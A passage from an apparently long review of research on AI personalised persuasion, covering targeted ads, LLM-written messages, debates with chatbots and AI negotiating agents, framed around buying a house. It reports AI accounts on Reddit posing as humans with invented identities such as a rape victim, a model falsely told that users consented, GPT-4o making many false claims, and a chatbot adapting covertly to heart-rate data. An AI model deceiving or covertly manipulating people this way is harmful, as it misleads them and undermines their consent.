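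People's stated privacy concerns were often not the best predictor of what they would share. One participant agreed that it bothered them when online companies asked for personal information, but also reported often giving chatbots details such as their name and phone number. Both of these are self-reports, since the studies didn't observe what anyone shared. For a negotiator, this means a seller's stated fear is weaker evidence of what she will accept than it seems. She may dread an empty house in September and still refuse to take $5,000 less to avoid it.

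### Rehearsing against a simulated seller

A buyer can practise on a model playing the seller to find gaps in his arguments and questions he can't answer. This practice is much less useful for deciding what to offer, because a simulated seller is likely to be easier to persuade than the real one. A sentence about the risks of waiting might get an $8,000 concession from the simulated seller and nothing from the real one. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with twins, even the twins with the most data typically responded about five times as strongly as people did. The Columbia twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted.

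Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose using AI agents to study negotiation because an agent can keep the same manner throughout, even against a hostile opponent, while people's manner changes as they tire or lose their temper. This consistency helps researchers isolate the effect of warmth, but it makes an agent a poor stand-in for a seller who has just taken offence. Vaccaro and Curhan advise treating negotiations between AI agents as informative about human ones but not interchangeable with them, and checking the results against smaller samples of real people.

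A buyer can rehearse against several simulated sellers instead of one that is supposed to copy the real seller. One might care most about the date, another might care most about the price, and a third might have another offer. An opening that works tolerably against all three doesn't depend on the buyer reading the real seller correctly.

He can also compare predictions made with and without personal data, as the Columbia group did. Before each of her replies arrives, he asks for one prediction from a model given everything he knows about her and another from a model given only the details of the house and the offers so far. Four or five replies are too few to prove that the first model can predict her. But if the two predictions keep matching, he is practising against the model's version of a typical seller.

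## Experiments with single messages written to fit the reader

To measure what tailoring adds, an experiment should compare a tailored message with the best generic one, meaning the text that persuades best on average when everyone receives it, rather than with no message. Many experiments instead use a message written for the opposite kind of reader, which may persuade less well than a generic one.

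### When a tailored message pays

Suppose a message that fits its reader raises agreement by m percentage points more than the generic message does, and one that doesn't fit does l points worse than the generic message. If the sender's profile is right with probability q, targeting changes the average result by

qm − (1 − q)l

This is positive only if q is greater than l/(m + l), the break-even accuracy.

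A charity might write one letter for anxious readers and another for calm ones. If a letter that fits its reader does 2 points better than a generic letter, and one that doesn't fit irritates the reader and does 6 points worse, the charity needs to sort readers with 75% accuracy (6/8) to break even. Language models reach about 65% from a conversation. At that accuracy, targeting would do 0.8 points worse on average than sending everyone the generic letter.

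Targeting only people with extreme scores can work better. For people two standard deviations above average, an r of .44 gives 84% accuracy, and targeting gains 0.7 points. An r of .29 gives only 73% accuracy for the same group, so the generic letter is still the better choice for them.

An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched letters measures m + l, where m is how much better the matched letter does than a generic one and l is how much worse the mismatched letter does. In this example the difference would be 8 points, 2 of which are the matched letter's gain over the generic letter. The difference could also be 8 points if the matched letter did no better than the generic one.

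The value of a profile also depends on how good the generic message is. Suppose half the readers are anxious and half are calm, and m and l are the same for both letters. Sending everybody the "anxious" letter instead of the generic one would change the average result by (m − l)/2. If m were larger than l, the "anxious" letter would do better than the generic one without any profiling. When profiling is compared with the best single letter, the break-even accuracy in this case is at least 50%. Researchers seldom search for the best generic message, and a weak one makes the profile look more valuable than it is.

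### Facebook ads aimed by Likes

The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the MyPersonality data to find Likes that were typical of people high or low on a trait. They then inferred each user's personality from a single Like. For example, they treated users who liked "Stargate" as introverted and users who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverted.

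The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote ads for introverts and ads for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Matched ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 for mismatched ads, a 54% increase. Matching made no difference to clicks. The campaign had no generic ad for comparison.

Only the third campaign included a standard ad. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", while the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. Of the people reached by the tailored ad, 0.37% installed the game, compared with 0.32% for the usual ad. Both ads were aimed at the same audience, so the calmer text may simply have been a better ad for this game. The researchers report further analyses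 suggesting that this does not fully explain the difference.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter to the journal. Facebook's software predicts who in the advertiser's chosen audience will respond to each ad, and favours those people instead of picking at random. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales may come from who saw each ad rather than how well it fitted them.

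The second campaign, for a crossword app, shows why this matters, because the whole benefit of matching came from the audience in which delivery was most uneven. Among people selected for low openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad 8,926, with install rates of 0.96% and 0.41%. Among people selected for high openness, the two ads reached similar numbers, and the matched ad did slightly worse (0.48% against 0.54%).

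This doesn't prove that delivery caused the difference. Reach was much more even in the beauty campaign, although two groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign individual users to ads at random before the software chose which users to reach.

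### Appeals to hopes and fears

Language models removed the need for a copywriter to write each version. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages by GPT-3 and ChatGPT on 1,788 people, using profiles from questionnaires. Of the 33 effects, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction. Most of the tests measured whether people with more of a trait preferred the message written for it. As the researchers acknowledge, such tests cannot show how much of an effect came from matched messages working better and how much from mismatched messages working worse.

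One of their tests used a trait unusually close to hopes and fears. Psychologists distinguish between people who pursue goals mainly to attain something good and people who pursue them mainly to prevent something bad. The questionnaire that measures this includes an item on how often someone imagines achieving their hopes and aspirations. ChatGPT wrote one message encouraging exercise for each kind of person. Participants leaned slightly towards the message that fitted them, but with 192 participants the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

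For *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one line of phone advertising for people high in openness and another for people high in neuroticism. They showed ads to 400 people, who later answered a personality questionnaire. After seeing the ad written for them, readers high in openness rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other readers. The ad for readers high in neuroticism did not appeal to them more than to others. They rated it 3.77 and everyone else rated it 4.15, though this difference could be due to chance.

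Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become wary when an ad touches on their anxieties. If so, a letter that dwells on the risk of an empty house could make a worried seller wary too. But a one-line phone ad is a weak test of this, because few people are afraid of choosing the wrong phone. Neither experiment addressed a fear that readers already had about a decision they faced.

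The phone study didn't include a generic ad either. Its second experiment dropped personalisation and asked 800 people to choose between an AI-made ad and a human-made one, both built on the same principle of persuasion, such as expert authority or popularity. They chose the AI's ad 59% of the time. The AI had no data about them, so this advantage came entirely from the quality of the text and pictures.

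The final study by Matz and colleagues compared tailored ads with generic ones. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, and had ChatGPT write ads tailored to each person's most extreme trait. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. When each person's answers to the two ads were compared, the difference was $58. For a pair of Nike sneakers, neither comparison showed a reliable difference.

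The Rome result is evidence that a message matched to the reader can beat a generic one, but the conditions were favourable. The profiles were accurate, since scores from the two questionnaires had an average correlation of .88, and nobody had to pay for the trip. The generic ads came from a prompt that simply asked for "a short ad". The three tailored Rome ads printed in the paper are also longer than the generic one, so some of the gain may come from extra detail about Rome.

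### A dispute over political messages

Two 2024 papers that are often cited against each other conflict less than they seem to. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's openness. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no gain from messages that GPT-4 wrote to fit the reader.

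Simchon and colleagues gave British participants ten ads each and asked how persuasive they were. A language model had scored every ad for its appeal to open-minded people, and participants filled in a questionnaire on their own openness. The researchers then measured the mismatch between reader and ad as

|z(reader's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average. Ads with a larger mismatch got lower ratings. The effect was clear for real Facebook ads, less than half as strong for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten, and not statistically significant for versions by the older GPT-3. Simchon and colleagues estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move about 2.5% of readers past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. They argue that this could matter in a close election.

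A follow-up from the same group, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that readers who had been warned still rated matched ads as more persuasive. Both papers compare matched ads with mismatched ones, so neither shows whether a matched ad is more persuasive than a good generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts made that comparison with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported up to ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument for a political position while they waited. Participants got an argument based on their real attributes, one based on false attributes, or a generic one. A control group read nothing. The table gives the increase in agreement over the control group, in percentage points.

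| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, matched messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones. If that figure is right, m is negative and targeting fails even with perfect profiles. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8, so chance could explain the difference, but a large advantage for matching is unlikely in this setting. Telling GPT-4 more about the reader made no clear difference either.

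Matched messages beat mismatched ones by 1.7 points. The difference is also not statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the small effect that Simchon and colleagues found. Both papers' results are consistent with mismatched messages doing harm and matched ones adding little or nothing. The outcomes also differ, since Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's agreement with a policy and Simchon and colleagues measured their opinion of an ad.

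Matched messages did better than generic ones only on the issue of digital privacy. But messages based on false attributes did just as well there, so the match can't explain the advantage.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the Rome study, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages and that demographic facts were too crude a basis for personalising them. They thought rich psychological data would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the messages were barely personalised but dispute that demographic facts are too crude. They cite decades of research showing that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and they note that real campaigns have access to these facts but rarely to personality scores. They also say they never claimed that personalisation can't work.

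The main question is whether a personality score helps a model persuade someone in ways a voter file can't. None of these experiments gave the same model both kinds of profile and tested the resulting messages against one generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts themselves cite earlier research by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which found that messages targeted by demographic and political attributes did beat untargeted ones on some issues.

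They also suggest that a more powerful model might benefit more from personal data than GPT-4 did in July 2023. It might do so by avoiding the stereotyped arguments they suspect GPT-4 used. But a stronger model also writes better generic messages, so the advantage of personalized messages over generic ones could stay the same or shrink.

### Donation appeals

In a more recent experiment, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, 2026) showed Americans six short social media posts from cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people. Each participant could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, and others were written for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants saw posts written for their own group and for an opposite one. For example, a religious, right-leaning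 man of 60 might see a post written for young, left-leaning women with no religion.

In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts for the wrong group did worse. In the second, with 642 participants, a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, a generic post 11.1%, and a post for the wrong group 11.0%. The gain from tailoring correctly (m) was therefore 2.6 points and the loss from tailoring to the wrong group (l) was 0.1, so tailoring breaks even when about 4% of posts are matched to the right group.

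Such a low figure is a reason for caution. If posts that partly fitted a reader performed somewhere between those that fitted fully and those that didn't fit at all, a charity could have raised more than the generic posts did by sending one group's post to everybody. The generic posts were therefore probably not the best possible ones. Chance could also explain the low figure, particularly as the AI's posts were the same in both studies and only the human-written ones were new. Participants in the second study also rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive.

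The result also doesn't show whether tailored posts raise total giving. All six charities competed for the same ten-cent bonus, so a tailored post may have taken money from the other five without making anyone more generous. To find out, Caffier and colleagues would have needed to show some people only tailored posts and others only generic ones.

Whether an AI or a human wrote the post mattered about as much as whom the post addressed. In the second study, the AI's posts received 13.3% of the bonus and the human-written posts received 10.5%, even though the human writers were addressing people like themselves and competing for a $10 prize.

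Combining studies can't yet settle how much tailoring adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Only one of the seven used personalisation, and it tested debates instead of single messages. More studies of personalisation exist, but the meta-analysis included only those that compared AI with humans, which the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts did not do, and its search ended in May 2025.

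### The Reddit experiment

All of these experiments except the Facebook campaigns took their profiles from what people reported about themselves. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test inference and persuasion together on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta".

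From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used accounts posing as ordinary members to post replies written by language models. Some replies drew only on the text of the post. For others, a second model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history, and the model writing the reply tailored it to those guesses. A third group came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

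According to the researchers' draft summary, which has not been peer reviewed, tailored replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic replies about 17%, replies from the specially trained model about 9%, and human replies about 3%. Using the reader's profile added only about one percentage point over generic replies, a difference that could easily be chance, though news reports concentrated on the sixfold advantage over humans.

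The posters had not filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers couldn't check how often the guesses were right. A gain of one point could mean that accurate guesses helped a little, or that they helped a lot but wrong guesses cancelled most of the benefit. The comparison with humans is also hard to interpret, because the AI supported its arguments with invented life stories, which an honest human member could not do. It claimed in different replies to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

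The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Forum members had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI replies. The moderators objected to the false identities and to the researchers profiling people who came to discuss sensitive subjects. They also said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on general values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. In one instruction, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

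The researchers answered that they had read every reply before it was posted, that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. Their review doesn't answer the objection about false identities, because they approved the replies that used those identities. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The team then decided not to publish the study.

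## Experiments with conversations adapted to the person

A single message is based on a guess about what will matter to its reader. In a conversation, a chatbot can respond to what the person writes back, so it adapts to them somewhat even without a profile. Experiments that give a chatbot personal data in advance therefore measure only how much the data adds to what the chatbot learns during the conversation.

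### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants argued for a side the researchers picked at random, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

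People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If half of the people who debate a human reach a given level of agreement with their opponent, their odds of reaching it are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64%. The same increase in odds would raise a probability of 10% to 17%, and a probability of 80% to 88%.

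In a simpler analysis, people who debated the personalised GPT-4 moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent on the five-point scale than people who debated a human. Part of this gap is because people in the human debates tended to move away from their opponent's view. Having to argue for a position may have strengthened their belief in it.

The 81.2% combines two changes, since it compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without any. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds than a human, a difference that could be chance. Only the first result is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because both results compare GPT-4 with a human rather than comparing its two versions with each other.

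When Salvi and colleagues compared personalised GPT-4 directly with the plain version, personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 60%. The original article called this difference significant (p = .04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to .07 in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, which would turn a 50% chance into anything from 49% to 69%. Personalisation may therefore have had no effect or a large one.

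The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, but it doesn't report the test needed to support this, which is whether the information helped GPT-4 more than it helped people. Humans who received the six facts had 15.7% lower odds than humans who didn't, though this could also be chance. People had only three or four minutes per stage to read the facts, think of a way to use them and write an argument.

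The experiment was already known before the correction through a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. That paper, based on 820 participants, reported a nearly identical figure of 81.7% and reached the same conclusion about GPT-4's skill at using personal data.

### Three ways of using personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which compared personalisation with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive. 76,977 British adults each talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

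The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the prompt. The researchers also trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more facts about the person, such as age, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the system drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In about half of these conversations, the reward model could also use the personal data.

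Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinions (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Each method added a similar amount, and none added more than 1 point. Conversations without the data shifted opinions by 8.5 points, according to the version accepted by *Science*, so the data made conversations about 5% more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion (pp) |
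|---|---|
| Personal data, average of the three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

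The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to post-training, the stage after initial training in which a developer shapes how the model behaves. Changes that OpenAI made for its own reasons apparently increased persuasiveness about eight times as much as adapting the conversation to the person did.

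The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Another was moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving the listener's own values. Both resemble psychological targeting, and both persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The models may have carried out these strategies clumsily, but the same models were persuasive when told to give facts and evidence.

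Strategies that led models to make more checkable factual claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested. These claims were often false. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive.

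### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI against people chosen for their skill at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, the persuaders tried to shift opinions on ten British policy questions.

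| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (pp) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the questions for everyone, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

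Forty-three debaters returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and could check at any time what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their 1-point improvement could be due to chance.

The AI had been sending replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers then shortened the AI's replies to about 55 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

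### Volume or insight

The limit reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted how far opinions moved (R² = .89). The relationship is logarithmic, so doubling the number of claims from 5 to 10 is associated with about the same gain as doubling it from 20 to 40.

This suggests that AI won by supplying more information. If it had won through insight into the listener, some of its advantage should have survived the limit, because a persuader who knows that someone fears losing their job can bring up that fear in 50 words. The limit lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense that it understood them by about 7. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on psychological tactics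 (stories, the other person's values or careful listening) than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The R² of .89 is less conclusive than it looks. It describes averages for 13 groups, and reveals little about why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The limit changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims, so people had more time to think of objections. The coached debaters also matched the slowed-down AI with far fewer claims. Coaching raised their count by 1.6, or 54%, which implies fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with the AI's 12. Something about their claims, or how they presented them, compensated for the smaller number.

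The experiment also couldn't show how much psychological insight helps an AI persuade. The AI had no profile of the person and was told to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier research. An AI told to find out what someone fears and base its arguments on that might have done better or worse. The experiment tested canvassers and debaters, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better.

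### Heart rate and pupil size

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, on adapting a conversation to a person's reactions as they happen. They had 24 people argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations on topics where they held a clear view, and the chatbot argued the opposite. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements after each reply and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

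While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's side with sensing than without. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

These effects are large, but they may have little to do with reading emotions. Turning the sensing off also removed the instructions to infer a state and adapt to it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the sensing from that of the instructions. In a preliminary test, judges who compared sample replies saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all of them when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only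 the measurements. The measurements therefore changed the model's replies, but only when it was told to use them. It may still have misread them, since a pulse can rise from fear, anger or enthusiasm.

The chatbot also asked questions less often when sensing was on. About 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% when sensing was off. People may have found statements more convincing than repeated questions. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the real measurements would not have made it more persuasive.

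After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. People may have become wary, but they may also have been tired of arguing, because the disclosure always came at the midpoint. How far their opinions moved did not drop comparably. One participant knew that the chatbot was using their signals but couldn't tell how.

### Why a profile might still help

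The profiles may have been too thin, which would reconcile these results. Salvi and colleagues, like Teeny and Matz, expect psychological data to work better than demographic facts. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models more than six facts, including each person's own explanation of their view, and still found a gain of less than half a point. For a political argument, someone's stated reasons are probably more useful than their neuroticism score. Neither experiment gave the model a personality profile or a list of the person's fears, so adding either could still help.

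Another possibility is that chatbots without a profile already choose information to suit the person. Someone who objects to a new railway because of its cost will usually say so, and the model can then talk about money without knowing the person's age or party. If so, a profile adds little because the conversation supplies the same information. The finding that conversations persuade people more than 200-word messages fits this explanation, but conversations also let the model say more. To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers could show people arguments the model wrote in a conversation with somebody else, and keep the number of claims the same.

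The reward model provides some indirect support. It raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims account for about 0.35 points, so the other 2 points or so must have come from something else. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, so it may have favoured replies that suited what the person had just written. It may also have favoured arguments that work on nearly everyone.

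Fit could even be part of the reason that more claims persuade more people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to include one to which the listener is receptive. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being one that matters to a particular person. The chance that at least one of n claims matters is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If a profile doubled the chance for each claim to 10%, the results would be 72% and 98%. The profile would add 26 percentage points for a persuader who can make 12 claims, but only 13 for one who can make 37.

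On this account, knowing the person helps most when the persuader can't say much. That would fit the debate experiment, in which GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage and the estimated gain from personal data, though uncertain, was fairly large. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between the texts GPT-4 wrote with and without the data, and suspect that it chose different issues to raise. The account fits less well with Hackenburg and Margetts's 200-word messages, which gained nothing from matching. Giving the slowed-down AI a profile of the person would test the account directly.

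A third explanation is that political opinions are a poor test of whether adapting to the person helps. The facts about a new tax are largely the same for everyone, so a well-informed generic argument can be quite persuasive. But whether to accept $404,000 for a house depends on the seller's own deadline, savings and worries. She would probably care more about an offer to close on 25 August than about 37 claims about the local housing market.

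The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to a real decision. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. The AI's instructions were again to provide information, this time about what a donation achieves, so the result shows that facts can persuade people to give small sums. The experiment didn't compare facts with an appeal to the donor's own hopes and fears.

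Earlier research cited in the same paper found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that a conversation's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on their behaviour. Experiments in which AI bargains with people or steers their purchases are a better guide to decisions with personal stakes.

### From paid conversations to real influence

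Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that such experiments make AI look more influential than it is. In Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, he writes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation that many would otherwise have avoided. The conversations with expert persuaders and with AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a political campaign that long.

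Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving of between a quarter and a half is modest given how little a chatbot costs to run. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't remove.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations in the three opinion experiments. 2,782 people from those experiments rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were not detectably more generous than anyone else when they received another £1.

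Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues see the remaining 1.9 points as an answer to a different objection, that participants only tell researchers what the researchers seem to want to hear. Politeness probably wouldn't last for months. But the remaining points show only that some of the original effect was real. The other 11 points could be a mixture of real changes that wore off and agreement that participants never meant.

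Defenders of the experiments can also point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to influence its users would not have to attract their attention first. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants could leave with full pay after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Repeated conversations might also keep an effect from fading, but none of these experiments tested that.

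Both limits matter less in a negotiation than in an election. The home seller will read the buyer's messages whether or not she enjoys them, because she wants to sell her house. If those messages persuade her to sign the contract in August, she is still bound by it even if their effect wears off by December.

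## Bargaining between AI agents that know the other side

A buyer and a seller can each have an AI agent negotiate for them. The agent is a language model that is given a goal and then makes and answers offers by itself. In experiments with two such agents, researchers can control what each side knows, so they can give one agent an accurate list of the other's priorities and see whether it gets a better deal. This tests whether an AI can use information about the other side, separately from whether it can get that information by reading a person.

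### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side had its own permitted range, and the ranges overlapped. For example, the buyer of a sedan could pay $20,000 to $45,000, and the seller could accept $25,000 to $55,000.

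Each agent also had private weights, drawn at random, that set how much it should care about each term. Its score for a contract was

U = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₂₀φ₂₀

Each φ describes one feature of the contract on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how high the price is within the agent's range, or whether the interior is luxury (1) or not (0). Each θ is the weight on that feature, and it is negative if the agent is supposed to dislike it. The ten terms produce 20 features because a term such as colour needs one for each option. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that 1 was the agent's ideal contract and 0 was the worst one its range allowed. Failing to agree also scored 0, so an agent could not improve its score by walking away from a contract within its range.

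In some negotiations, an agent received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to demand something in return for whatever the other side badly needed, and never to give anything away for free. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving the list to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for both agents, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average scores.

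| Who had the other side's list | Buyer (Qwen) | Seller (Qwen) | Buyer (DeepSeek) | Seller (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 0.640 | 0.411 |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.448 |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 0.710 | 0.395 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 0.681 | 0.440 |

Telling the Qwen seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Going by the reported standard errors, the buyer's gain is too large to put down to chance. Chance could explain the seller's loss, but the information is unlikely to have raised the seller's score by more than about 0.01. Informed buyers gained 0.016 with Qwen and lost 0.013 with DeepSeek, and chance could easily explain both differences.

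These averages appear to leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. Qwen agents failed to agree 13% of the time when neither side had a list, and 22% of the time when only the seller had one. If each failure counts as 0, giving the seller the list lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's (0.57 to 0.56). But the failure rates are unreliable. When the researchers reran the condition without lists for another experiment, only 5% of negotiations failed. With DeepSeek agents, giving the seller the list hardly affected the failure rate, so the buyer still gains when failures are counted.

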